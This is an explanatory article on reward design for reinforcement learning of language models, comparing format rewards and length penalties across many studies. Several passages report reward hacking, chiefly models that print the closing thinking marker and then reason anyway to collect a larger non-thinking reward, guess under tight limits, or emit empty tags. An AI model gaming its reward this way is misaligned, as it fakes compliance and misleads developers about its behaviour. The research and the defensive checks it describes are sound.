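A separate format reward may be unnecessary if a broken format already prevents the model from completing the task. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *InftyThink+* for a system that reasons in several rounds. The model ends each round by writing a summary, which a program inserts into the next round's prompt. If the program can't find the summary, the attempt ends and normally earns no task reward, so the accuracy reward already favours the correct format, as it does for FrameThinker.

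Both projects first fine-tuned their models on examples in the required format. This matters because the argument depends on some rollouts having both the right format and the right answer. A model that has never seen the format may produce no such rollouts, and then the accuracy reward has nothing to reinforce.

Enforcing a format too strictly can also harm training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) studies reinforcement learning on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It compares a reward for correctness alone with one that gives −1 to any response in the wrong format. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote much longer responses early in training without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format well at first, but its performance suffered later.

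A penalty of −1 for missing tags can give a correct answer a lower reward than a wrong answer that has them. Early in training, when a base model often misses the format, this discourages many of its correct answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* recommends keeping answers checkable while otherwise leaving the model free to explore.

### The case for including it

A format reward is more useful when the rest of the system can't function without the format. A search agent, for instance, has to put its query inside search tags, or the search never runs. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) tested a reward that pays $\lambda_f$ for a wrong answer in the correct format and $1 - \lambda_f$ for a correct answer in the wrong format. These values match the weighted sum

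$$R = (1 - \lambda_f)\,a + \lambda_f f$$

so a correct answer in the wrong format scores higher than a well-formatted wrong answer only when $\lambda_f$ is below 0.5.

Adding the format term consistently improved final performance, especially for base models. A small $\lambda_f$ had little effect, while one that was too large made the model worse. *SSRL* (2025), which trains models to search their own stored knowledge, also reports better results with a format reward on all its benchmarks, for both base and instruction-tuned models. Without the reward, responses became much longer.

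A format check can also help stop a model from skipping its reasoning. *Think Twice* (2025) trains a model to judge other models' responses by reasoning in two passes. When the developers removed the strict format check, the model skipped the reasoning and gave only a verdict. The simplest reward they tried, a right-or-wrong score for the verdict combined with a required format, worked best. But a format check doesn't always preserve the reasoning, because a model can produce the tags without useful text inside them, as in the nine-token responses.

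These results conflict less than they seem to. A format reward helped most when the model couldn't initially follow a format that the task needed. It was unnecessary when earlier fine-tuning had already taught the format, and harmful when a large format penalty outweighed the reward for correct answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* and the search-agent study both used base models, but format mattered more for search because the search engine receives a query only if the model formats it correctly, whereas a program can often find a mathematical answer without tags.

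If training stalls because the model never solves a problem, adding easier problems may work better than adding a format reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examines a task on which the base model never samples a correct answer, so the accuracy reward produces no learning. Several other training methods also had no success on the test set, but mixing in easier examples let the model learn without changing the algorithm or rewarding wrong answers.

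### Format and length as substitutes for answers

The results in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are surprising if a format reward alone can destroy accuracy. They trained models on mathematics without checking any answers against a reference. Their format reward was 1 if a program could read the final answer as valid mathematics. A second version added a length reward that was highest at half the maximum length, and a response with a broken format couldn't receive a positive total reward.

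The table shows average per cent accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks. The Llama model had extra training on mathematical reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the Mistral model is Mathstral, a mathematics version.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
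| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mistral-7B variant | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Xin and colleagues emphasise that rewarding format and length together reached more than 90% of the final score from correctness training in every model family. But that score includes what the models could already do before training. Measured as a share of the improvement from correctness training, the format reward alone achieved 91% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, just under 60% for Llama and 44% for Mistral. Adding the length reward raised the last two figures to 85% and 88%, so the combination still worked fairly well outside the Qwen family, though not as well as training with real answers.

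The apparent advantage over correctness training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also uncertain. More than half of the 3.8-point difference comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved two more of the 30 problems. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better with correctness training.

The substitute probably works by making existing abilities more reliable. During the first 15 steps, format-only training closely matched correctness training and produced about 85% of the total improvement. It then made little further progress, even after 100 steps. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already found a correct answer to 94.0% of the problems in MATH500, one of the three benchmarks, when given 64 attempts at each. After correctness training, the figure was 94.4%.

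Qwen models may also have seen some of the test problems before. *ParallelSearch* (2025) cites research in which models improved even with random rewards, and later work that attributes this to test data in Qwen's original training material. Xin and colleagues therefore tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three further benchmarks that they considered uncontaminated. Average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with a format reward alone, 18.8% with format and length rewards, and 16.3% with a correctness reward. Memorised test answers thus seem unlikely to explain the whole effect.

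The substitute may still fail on skills that the model hasn't learned. *ParallelSearch* trains models to split a question into several searches, and found that the choice of reward significantly affected performance. It attributes this to the models' original training text, which doesn't teach them to interact with a search engine in this way. Xin and colleagues likewise expect limited gains from their method when the base model is weak.

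The half-billion-parameter model's failure on GSM8K is consistent with that warning, but size may not be the reason, because the model's earlier training and required format also differed. Rewarding format and length is a reasonable experiment when reference answers are unavailable and the model is already strong at the task. When reference answers exist, these results give little reason to drop the accuracy reward.

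### Writing and sizing a format term

A developer can settle most of the design before a full training run:

1. **Measure compliance first.** Generate a few hundred responses with the intended prompt, and count how many pass the check and how many correct answers the extractor misses. If nearly all pass and a broken format already forfeits the accuracy reward, leave the format term out.

2. **Try to teach the format without a reward.** Xie and colleagues put the opening reasoning tag at the end of the prompt, which made the format much easier for a base model to follow. Fine-tuning on examples is more work, but FrameThinker needed only 2,392 of them to learn the basic syntax of its actions.

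3. **Check the whole response, but only for what the program needs.** Require each tag once and in order, exactly one final answer, and an immediate end after the last tag. Avoid rules about style, which can conflict with habits from earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, tended to write blocks of Python code that broke Logic-RL's format, and penalties didn't fully stop it.

4. **Test the check on deliberate cheats.** Write responses with empty reasoning tags, a copied question, reasoning inside the answer tags, several answers in one box, and nonsense after the answer. Score each one with the complete reward. If a cheat passes, tighten the rule or make sure that the payment for passing is small.

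5. **Calculate the largest safe weight.** Start by converting penalties into ranges. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a term that pays +1 or −1 has the same effect as one that pays 2 or 0. The format term for the research-idea model therefore had a range of 2, compared with 6 for accuracy. Then work out the break-even weight for format alone. Suppose honest reasoning on the hardest useful problems earns the accuracy reward 15% of the time and passes the format check 70% of the time. A blind guess earns the accuracy reward 5% of the time and always passes. The guess gives up 10 percentage points of accuracy and gains 30 of format compliance, so the format weight must be below $0.10 / 0.30$, or about a third of the accuracy weight. At a tenth of the accuracy weight, guessing would win only on problems where honest accuracy was below 8%.

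6. **Compare a few weights in short runs.** Include zero, because a very small format weight may do nothing and the term may not be needed. Record accuracy, format compliance and response length separately, and read some of the responses from each run. If the reasoning matters for its own sake, check that it is still there even when accuracy is stable.

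## Choosing a length penalty

Length is a matter of degree, unlike a format check, which a response either passes or fails. A designer who wants shorter responses therefore has to decide how much to penalize each extra token, at what length the penalty starts, and whether to compare each response with a fixed limit or with other rollouts. Models exploit badly chosen length penalties mainly by answering before they have solved the problem or by moving their reasoning to a part of the response that the penalty doesn't count.

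As before, $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $L$ is the number of tokens in the response.

### A fixed price per token

The simplest design charges a price $\lambda$ for every token:

$$R = a - \lambda L$$

The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so on a question the model can't solve, it maximizes its reward by stopping at once. On other questions, an extra token increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $\lambda$. If $p(L)$ is that chance after $L$ tokens, the expected reward peaks where $p'(L) = \lambda$. Reasoning usually has diminishing returns, so the length that maximizes this reward is shorter than the length that maximizes accuracy, even when training works perfectly.

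In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this reward on Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about one billion parameters that they had already fine-tuned on short worked solutions. They set $\lambda$ to 0.005, so the penalty for 200 tokens equals the reward for a correct answer. The table gives results on GSM8K, with the reward estimated as accuracy minus 0.005 times the average length.

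| GSM8K | Accuracy | Average tokens | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| Step 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

The model's reward rose even though it lost a third of its accuracy, so the optimiser did what the designers had rewarded. Cutting 49 tokens raised the reward by 0.245, while the lost accuracy lowered it by only 0.183. The two effects would have cancelled out at a penalty of $0.183 / 49$, or about 0.0037 per token. At a penalty of 0.003 per token, the original model would have received a reward of about 0.30 and the final one 0.27. Training with that penalty might still have found some other bad policy, but it would not have favoured this one.

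The same estimate for GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, is −0.33 before training, so an empty response, which earns 0, would have scored higher than the average attempt. On the much easier MultiArith problems, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.9% and the estimated reward fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75. The policy had shortened these answers more than would maximize the reward, perhaps because it learned to shorten answers on harder problems and did the same here.

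This run is an unusually harsh test. Responses averaged 78 tokens at the start, so they contained little padding to remove. The run was also a baseline for the paper's own compression method, and the paper reports only one penalty size for it. Its KL coefficient of 0.04, 40 times the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, did not prevent the loss. For a model that writes 10,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.005 per token would subtract 50 points from an answer worth 1, so a designer can't copy a per-token penalty from one model to another without considering their usual response lengths.

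One variant charges only correct answers:

$$R = a(1 - \lambda L)$$

If correct and wrong answers had the same average length, this reward would have been higher for the original Llama model (about 0.33) than for the final one (about 0.30). But under the variant, a correct answer longer than $1/\lambda$ tokens earns less than a wrong one. Under GRPO, its advantage can turn negative at a shorter length if most of its group is correct but shorter. Xie, Liu and colleagues used this form for their main method with $\lambda = 0.01$, so the crossover is at 100 tokens.

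### Hard and soft limits

Truncation sets a limit $L_{\max}$ and stops generation there during training. An unfinished response usually contains no answer that the program can extract, so it scores as a failure:

$$R = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Some developers give failures a negative reward instead of 0. Either way, truncation encourages the model to finish within the length limit, but not to shorten a response that already fits.

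*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* tested three token limits on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's responses. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,177 to 2,915 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%. With a limit of 4,096, length fell to 1,646 tokens and accuracy to 49.4%. Under this tighter limit, accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, from 28.9% to 19.2% on AIME 2024 compared with 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500.

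More than three quarters of the AIME responses were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of those on MATH500. Truncation encourages guessing on problems that need such long responses. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens and the limit is 8,192, a full solution never earns a reward, but a guess sometimes does. The ThinkPrune method reduces this incentive by lowering the limit in three stages, which gives the model time to learn shorter solutions before the next cut.

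Truncation also makes the reward noisier, because a sound solution that runs slightly over the limit scores the same as nonsense. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces the cliff with a slope. It adds this term to the accuracy reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < L \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

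The developers set $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$, the width of the slope, to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. Their accuracy reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway down the slope, earns 0.5. A correct answer at the end of the slope earns 0, still more than any wrong answer.

Ordinary GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter base model to 30% accuracy on AIME 2024. Leaving truncated responses out of the update raised this to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty then raised it to 41%. The developers added these changes one after another, so the penalty's three-point gain may depend on the order.

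The soft penalty is hard to exploit by guessing, since most responses end before the penalty begins. But it does little to make ordinary responses more efficient, because a model can fill its first 16,384 tokens with repetition without a length penalty.

### Bonuses relative to other rollouts

A fixed limit requires the designer to know a reasonable length in advance. Moonshot AI avoided this in *Kimi k1.5* by comparing each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

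$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Here $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of those two responses. A correct response receives $b_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $b_i$ if $b_i$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group contains correct answers of 400 and 800 tokens and wrong answers of 600 and 1,200 tokens. If accuracy is worth 1 point, the correct answers earn totals of 1.5 and 1, and the wrong ones earn 0 and −0.5. If all four had been wrong, the longest would still have earned −0.5 and the others 0, so the update would have discouraged the longest attempt at a problem the model couldn't yet solve.

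Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use a smoother comparison and apply it only to correct answers:

$$R_i = a_i\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \text{mean}(L)}{\text{std}(L)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation come from responses to the same question. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.8 if its length is average, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. Every correct answer earns at least 0.6, so no wrong answer can score higher than a correct one.

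Relative bonuses keep rewarding shorter responses, because even after responses shrink from 1,000 tokens to 300, some are still longer than average. Under the *Kimi k1.5* formula, a correct answer of 510 tokens scores a full point less than one of 500 if they are the longest and shortest in the group. According to the adaptive-shaping paper, models exploit this by becoming too brief, particularly on simple questions. The paper found a larger drop on MATH500 with Arora and Zanette's reward than with other methods.

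*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares released models, and its results support this diagnosis. Two of the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and happen to use the same average of 6,039 tokens across five mathematics benchmarks. The one trained with ThinkPrune's limit of about 4,000 tokens scored 36.7%, close to the original model's 37.0%. The one trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty scored 33.2%.

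The two models scored nearly the same on AIME 2024. The largest gap was on Minerva, the benchmark where the original model had written least. The relative penalty cut responses there to 1,444 tokens and accuracy to 19.7%, while the ThinkPrune model used 3,353 tokens and scored 28.3%. The two training runs may have differed in other ways, but a relative penalty does seem to shorten already short answers too much.

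A relative bonus also needs the policy to produce some short answers to reward. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, sampled 500 responses to one problem from a 7-billion-parameter model, and almost none were under 1,000 tokens. They therefore cut some rollouts off partway through the reasoning and prompted the model to answer immediately. Their bonus compares only correct answers, and even the longest receives a minimum amount. On a benchmark of Olympiad problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 46% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.6%.

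### Centring the penalty

Another apparent safeguard is to make the length terms in each group add up to zero. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, tried this with a model that does latent reasoning, passing its internal state from step to step instead of writing words. The model also decides when to stop. For correct answers, the length term was

$$-\lambda\,\frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

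where $\bar{L}$, $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the average, shortest and longest lengths among the correct answers. Wrong answers received no length term. If three correct answers take 4, 6 and 8 steps, their terms are $+0.5\lambda$, 0 and $-0.5\lambda$. The total reward of a group can then rise only if more answers are correct, which should remove any reason to trade accuracy for length.

Ning and colleagues nevertheless found that the centred penalty, used alone, could shorten reasoning and lower accuracy. This is probably because GRPO reinforces individual rollouts rather than maximising the group's total reward, so it still reinforces the shortest correct answer most. When every answer in a group is correct, centring has no effect because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward.

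They then reversed the sign of the length term on harder questions. If every rollout for a question was correct, shorter answers earned more reward. Otherwise, longer correct answers earned more. The coefficient was 0.1 for the length reward and only 0.0001 for the length penalty, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges even a tiny difference in reward when all answers are correct.

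With this rule, one version of the 1-billion-parameter model cut its reasoning on grade-school problems from 8 tokens to 3.8, and its accuracy went from 49.7% to 50.1%. Another version, which began with a more variable reasoning length, went from 10.3 tokens to 3.9, but its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%. The rule evidently helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay as accurate.

### Requested lengths and adaptive limits

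Some developers want the user to choose the length. L1, a method by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, puts a target $L_T$ in the prompt and has two forms of reward:

$$R_{\text{exact}} = a - \lambda|L - L_T|$$

$$R_{\text{max}} = a \cdot \text{clip}\big(\lambda(L_T - L) + \delta,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The exact form rewards hitting the target, so a model that finishes early gains by adding filler, and a wrong answer of the right length gets no length penalty. If $\lambda$ were 0.0005, a correct answer 2,000 tokens away from the target would earn no more than a wrong answer exactly on it. In the maximum form, the target is an upper limit. A correct answer at the target earns $\delta$, a shorter one earns up to 1, and the reward for a longer one falls gradually to 0. Wrong answers always earn 0.

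Training a model to meet requested lengths takes many examples across the whole range of lengths. The adaptive-shaping paper found that the maximum form gave stable rewards with a window of 4,096 tokens. With a window of 16,384 tokens, rewards fluctuated because there were too few examples near each target length.

That paper's own method, LASER, uses a fixed target but pays a bonus for meeting it, instead of failing responses that miss it:

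$$R = r + 0.5\,a\,\mathbb{1}[L \le L_T]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The base reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid format. A correct answer therefore earns 1.5 within the target and 1 beyond it, so a long, correct solution still scores higher than a short, wrong one.

LASER can still encourage rushed reasoning. A quick attempt with accuracy $p$ earns $2p - 0.5$ on average, and a careful attempt that exceeds the target length, with accuracy $q$, earns $1.5q - 0.5$. The quick attempt earns more whenever $p > 0.75q$. For example, if careful reasoning succeeds 80% of the time, the model earns more by switching to a shorter method that succeeds 61% of the time.

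The LASER-D variant gives harder questions a higher limit. It sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by the share of rollouts that are correct, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds. About every 20 steps, it resets each group's limit, using about 500 problems to estimate how many complete, correct responses would fit. Another variant, LASER-DE, also rewards wrong answers for running past the limit, in the hope that more exploration will lead to a solution. On AIME 2024, these adaptive methods raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.1 points while using 63% fewer tokens.

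Adaptive limits don't make every response shorter, because they give no extra reward for making a correct answer shorter than its limit. In tests by Han and colleagues, LASER-D reduced AIME responses by about 35% but roughly doubled those on GSM8K, from 468 to 1,073 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 469 to 965 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Han and colleagues consider the added length unnecessary, but accuracy on GSM8K also rose, by 8.9 and 4.6 points respectively. Their own method nearly matched LASER-D's accuracy on the smaller model with 605 tokens, but on the larger one it scored 86.1%, against LASER-D's 91.6%.

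### Charging only for what follows the answer

Every design so far treats all tokens alike. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) instead charges a correct response for the share of its tokens that come after it first states the right answer:

$$R = R_C - \frac{L - L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

$R_C$ is the reward for correctness and format, and $L_{\text{first}}$ is the number of tokens up to the first statement of the right answer. If the right answer first appears at token 3,000 of a 5,000-token response, the penalty is 0.4. The penalty does not apply to tokens a model uses on a wrong answer before correcting it.

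This penalty targets repeated checking, but a model could avoid it by not stating the answer until the end. The program also finds the answer by matching text, so a lucky guess early in the reasoning could make all the later work count as waste.

On Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning with this penalty cut average length from 8,295 to 6,303 tokens, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.8%. The paper also compares methods on a score that gives more credit for correct answers reached in fewer tokens. The original model and a soft limit both scored 71.6, truncation at 8,000 tokens scored 72.7, and a penalty of the *Kimi k1.5* type scored 70.5. The paper's full method, which first fine-tunes the model on shortened examples, scored up to 76.6. Its penalty alone scored 73.2, only slightly above truncation, so most of the advantage came from the fine-tuning.

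### Reasoning where the penalty doesn't count it

A model can also keep its long reasoning and change only where it appears. Hybrid reasoning models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length inside a marked block, and a non-thinking mode, in which they leave the block empty and give a solution directly. To save tokens, some developers pay more for correct answers in non-thinking mode. Gan and colleagues describe a reward of this kind from a method called AutoThink:

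| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

The program counts a response as non-thinking if it starts with the marker that closes the thinking block. A model can therefore print this marker and then reason anyway. With accuracy $p$, this disguised reasoning earns $3p - 1$ on average, while thinking inside the block with the same accuracy earns $p$. The disguised reasoning earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. At 80% accuracy, it earns 1.4 instead of 0.8.

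Gan and colleagues found this behaviour in the 1.5-billion-parameter model from AutoThink's first training stage. On AIME 2024, its non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses. The non-thinking responses contained phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and in one example the model closed the thinking block a second time.

One earlier remedy, AdaptThink, sets a single token limit for all non-thinking responses. A limit loose enough for a direct solution to a competition problem leaves room to think about an easy one, while a tighter limit penalizes direct solutions to hard problems. Another method, Thinkless, first fine-tunes the model on about two million examples of thinking and non-thinking responses. This works well against disguised thinking but needs about 50 times as much data as the reinforcement learning.

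Gan and colleagues propose a separate length limit for non-thinking responses to each question. They base it on the solutions that the model writes after it finishes thinking, which should be about as long as a genuine non-thinking answer. If three thinking rollouts end with solutions of 400, 500 and 600 tokens, the method doubles the average to set a limit of 1,000. A non-thinking response over the limit earns −2, even if it is correct. If a group contains no thinking rollouts, the limit defaults to 1,000 tokens.

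To test the limit, they trained a version without it and counted how often non-thinking responses contained words associated with reasoning. The share was 3.9% after 100 steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. With the limit, it was 5.1% after 500 steps. A developer who had checked only the first 100 steps would have missed the problem. The word count is an imperfect test because a model can reason without writing "wait", but response lengths also suggest that the limit reduces reasoning in non-thinking responses. The final model's non-thinking responses averaged 837 tokens across five benchmarks, compared with 5,876 for AutoThink's first stage.

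Overall, average length fell 54%, from 12,736 to 5,893 tokens, while accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. On hard problems, little of the saving came from switching modes, because the model used non-thinking mode for under 2% of its AIME responses. Its thinking responses had also become much shorter, probably partly because training cut them off at about 16,000 tokens.

A word list can also serve as the penalty. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was meant to answer without extended reasoning but had begun to reason in its visible answers. Its developers reduced the reward for correct responses in three tiers, according to how many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" they contained. Near the end of training, mathematics responses contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from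 0.75 to 0.21, so the responses must also have become much shorter. The shorter responses make it less likely that the model had merely learned to reason without the listed words, though that is always possible with a fixed list.

### Matching the design to the purpose

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists many training-based studies of length that used models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses. It also cites findings that these fine-tuned models follow instructions to skip reasoning, while models trained directly by reinforcement learning often reason anyway. The table can therefore guide what to try first, but its ranking may not hold for every model.

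| Purpose | Design to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent runaway responses | Soft penalty near a generous limit | Padding below the penalty's starting point |
| Meet a strict limit in use | Truncation, lowered in stages | Guessing on the hardest problems |
| Reduce the average cost of mixed questions | Bonus for correct answers within a limit that depends on difficulty | Longer answers to easy questions |
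| Remove repeated checking | Charge for tokens after the first correct answer | Delayed answers |
| Let users set the length | Requested maximum | Unstable training over a wide range |
| Shorten answers when no sensible limit is known | Relative bonus for correct answers, on questions the model nearly always solves | Answers that keep shrinking |
| Trade accuracy for tokens at a known price | Fixed price per token | Giving up on hard questions |

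A fixed per-token penalty is right only if the developer would accept the trade it implies, which at 0.005 per token is giving up one correct answer to save 200 tokens. For the other designs, the lengths of the model's existing correct answers are a better starting point than a round number. A limit that would exclude most correct answers to the hardest useful problems is too low to start with.

A training run with no length term is also a useful baseline. One of the released models that Gan and colleagues tested had been trained by Arora and Zanette with the penalty set to zero. It used 9,456 tokens on average, down from the original model's 12,736, and was slightly more accurate. A developer who compared a penalised model only with the original would wrongly attribute this reduction to the penalty.

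The length count should cover the whole response, including anything after the thinking block. Where two modes earn different rewards, the developer should also record each mode's length separately, because the overall average can fall while the supposedly direct answers get longer.

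## What shorter reasoning costs

A length penalty can remove necessary steps from a model's reasoning as well as repetition. Researchers disagree about why the necessary steps are lost. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, attribute the loss to the penalty itself, which keeps favoring shorter responses after the easily removed text is gone. Seven months earlier, NVIDIA's researchers had argued in *DLER* that even the crudest penalty can preserve accuracy if the developer fixes the rest of the training algorithm.

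### The case against the penalty

Wang and colleagues trained models with the soft limit from *DAPO* and the relative bonus from *Kimi k1.5*, giving the length term a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2. A larger weight shortened responses faster but also lowered accuracy faster. On problems from AIME and HMMT, two American mathematics competitions, models trained with a larger weight also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

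Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness within each group of rollouts. Suppose a group contains correct answers of 400 and 600 tokens and wrong ones of 800 and 1,000. The correlation is −0.89, so favouring short responses also favours correct ones. If the wrong answers were the short ones, the correlation would be +0.89 and favouring short responses would reinforce mistakes. They define a negative correlation as overthinking and a positive one as underthinking. In these runs the correlation started negative and moved towards zero. They conclude that the penalty first removes the limited amount of text that can be cut safely, then begins to interfere with correctness.

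The correlation is a useful warning sign, but it may change partly because of the token limit. Training stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, so the longest responses in a group were sometimes unfinished and therefore wrong. This makes the correlation negative at the start, and it would move toward zero as fewer responses reached the limit, whether or not the reasoning got worse. Accuracy also fell before the correlation became positive, while the models were still overthinking by the study's definition. The correlation compares long and short responses from the same policy, so it can't show whether that policy has become worse than it was 100 steps earlier.

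A comparison at equal length is more convincing. Wang and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves the reward for correctness alone and adds a push towards the shortest correct response in each group. On Qwen3-4B, this method and the soft limit ended with almost the same average length across seven mathematics benchmarks (4,716 and 4,712 tokens), but accuracy was 71.3% with the alternative and 66.3% with the soft limit. Short responses alone therefore don't explain the soft limit's lower accuracy. One difference is that only the soft limit lowers the reward for a long, correct solution. These are single runs, but five points is a large gap over seven benchmarks.

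### The case against the optimiser

*DLER* uses plain truncation, giving no reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. Under this limit, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily during training with ordinary GRPO. NVIDIA's researchers attribute the loss to noisy advantage estimates, a narrowing of the model's choices, and too few informative questions. They change the algorithm to address each problem.

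The researchers measured how much noise truncation adds to the reward, using a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. When the limit was cut from 16,000 tokens to 4,000, the average variance of the advantages for a prompt rose from 0.29 to 0.40. GRPO can amplify this noise because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Under a tight limit, the only success among 16 rollouts may be a lucky guess, but it gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed.

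*DLER* still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch of just those two groups, the advantages would be 2.39 and 1.27. With this change, accuracy on AIME 2024 began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points above GRPO's at a similar length. The paper also gives a proof that noisier rewards bias the advantages, but the experiment is better evidence because the proof assumes that rewards follow a bell curve and counts a change of scale as bias.

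The second change concerns clipping, which normally stops an update from raising a token's probability by much more than 20%. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which often begin a new step of reasoning. (Mellum2's developers penalised some of the same words as signs of unwanted reasoning.) These words tend to have low probabilities, so a proportional cap limits them most, and a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in one update. If the policy can't make such words more likely, its outputs become less varied and it stops exploring other solutions, which is known as entropy collapse.

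DLER raises the cap on how much a token's probability can grow in one update to 28%. Over ten updates at that cap, the probability could grow almost twelvefold, compared with about sixfold under the usual cap. During training, the model's choices became less varied at first and then more varied again.

Many prompts gave GRPO nothing to compare because all 16 rollouts earned the same reward. Early in training, all 16 earned zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because every response exceeded the length limit. In the middle and later stages, all 16 succeeded on close to 40% of prompts. Dynamic sampling discards these prompts and draws new ones until the batch is full. Without it, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again towards the limit as harder questions entered the training batches.

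After 450 steps of the full recipe, the 7-billion-parameter model's average length on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen by 69%, from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens. The average for a 1.5-billion-parameter model had fallen by 77%, from 10,499 to 2,466. Accuracy rose on every benchmark for both models, although the larger model gained only 0.2 points on AIME 2024.

Much of the reduction in length came from failed attempts. On AIME 2024, the larger model's wrong responses fell from an average of 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108. Cutting a failed attempt short saves computation without reducing accuracy if more reasoning would still have led to a wrong answer.

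NVIDIA's researchers also combined their recipe with other penalties, including L1's maximum form and LASER. These penalties moved the model along the same curve of accuracy against length, and none produced responses that were both shorter and more accurate than the others'. The recipe improved the trade-off, but developers still had to choose how much accuracy to give up for shorter responses.

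### One answer or many

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for the best point on that curve. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with different length penalties and strengths, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with a penalty that held responses to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without one, at more than 12,000 tokens. Allowing the 1.5-billion-parameter model up to 64,000 tokens per response during testing did not remove the decline, so cut-off answers don't explain it.

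Nohara and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses to each problem and checked whether the most common answer was right. The accuracy of the most common answer kept improving as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of a single response had stopped rising or begun to fall.

An invented example with ten questions shows how both can be true:

| | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
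| Questions whose most common answer is right | 6 | 8 |
| Share of responses that are right on those questions | 90% | 65% |
| Share that are right on the other questions | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a single response | 62% | 56% |

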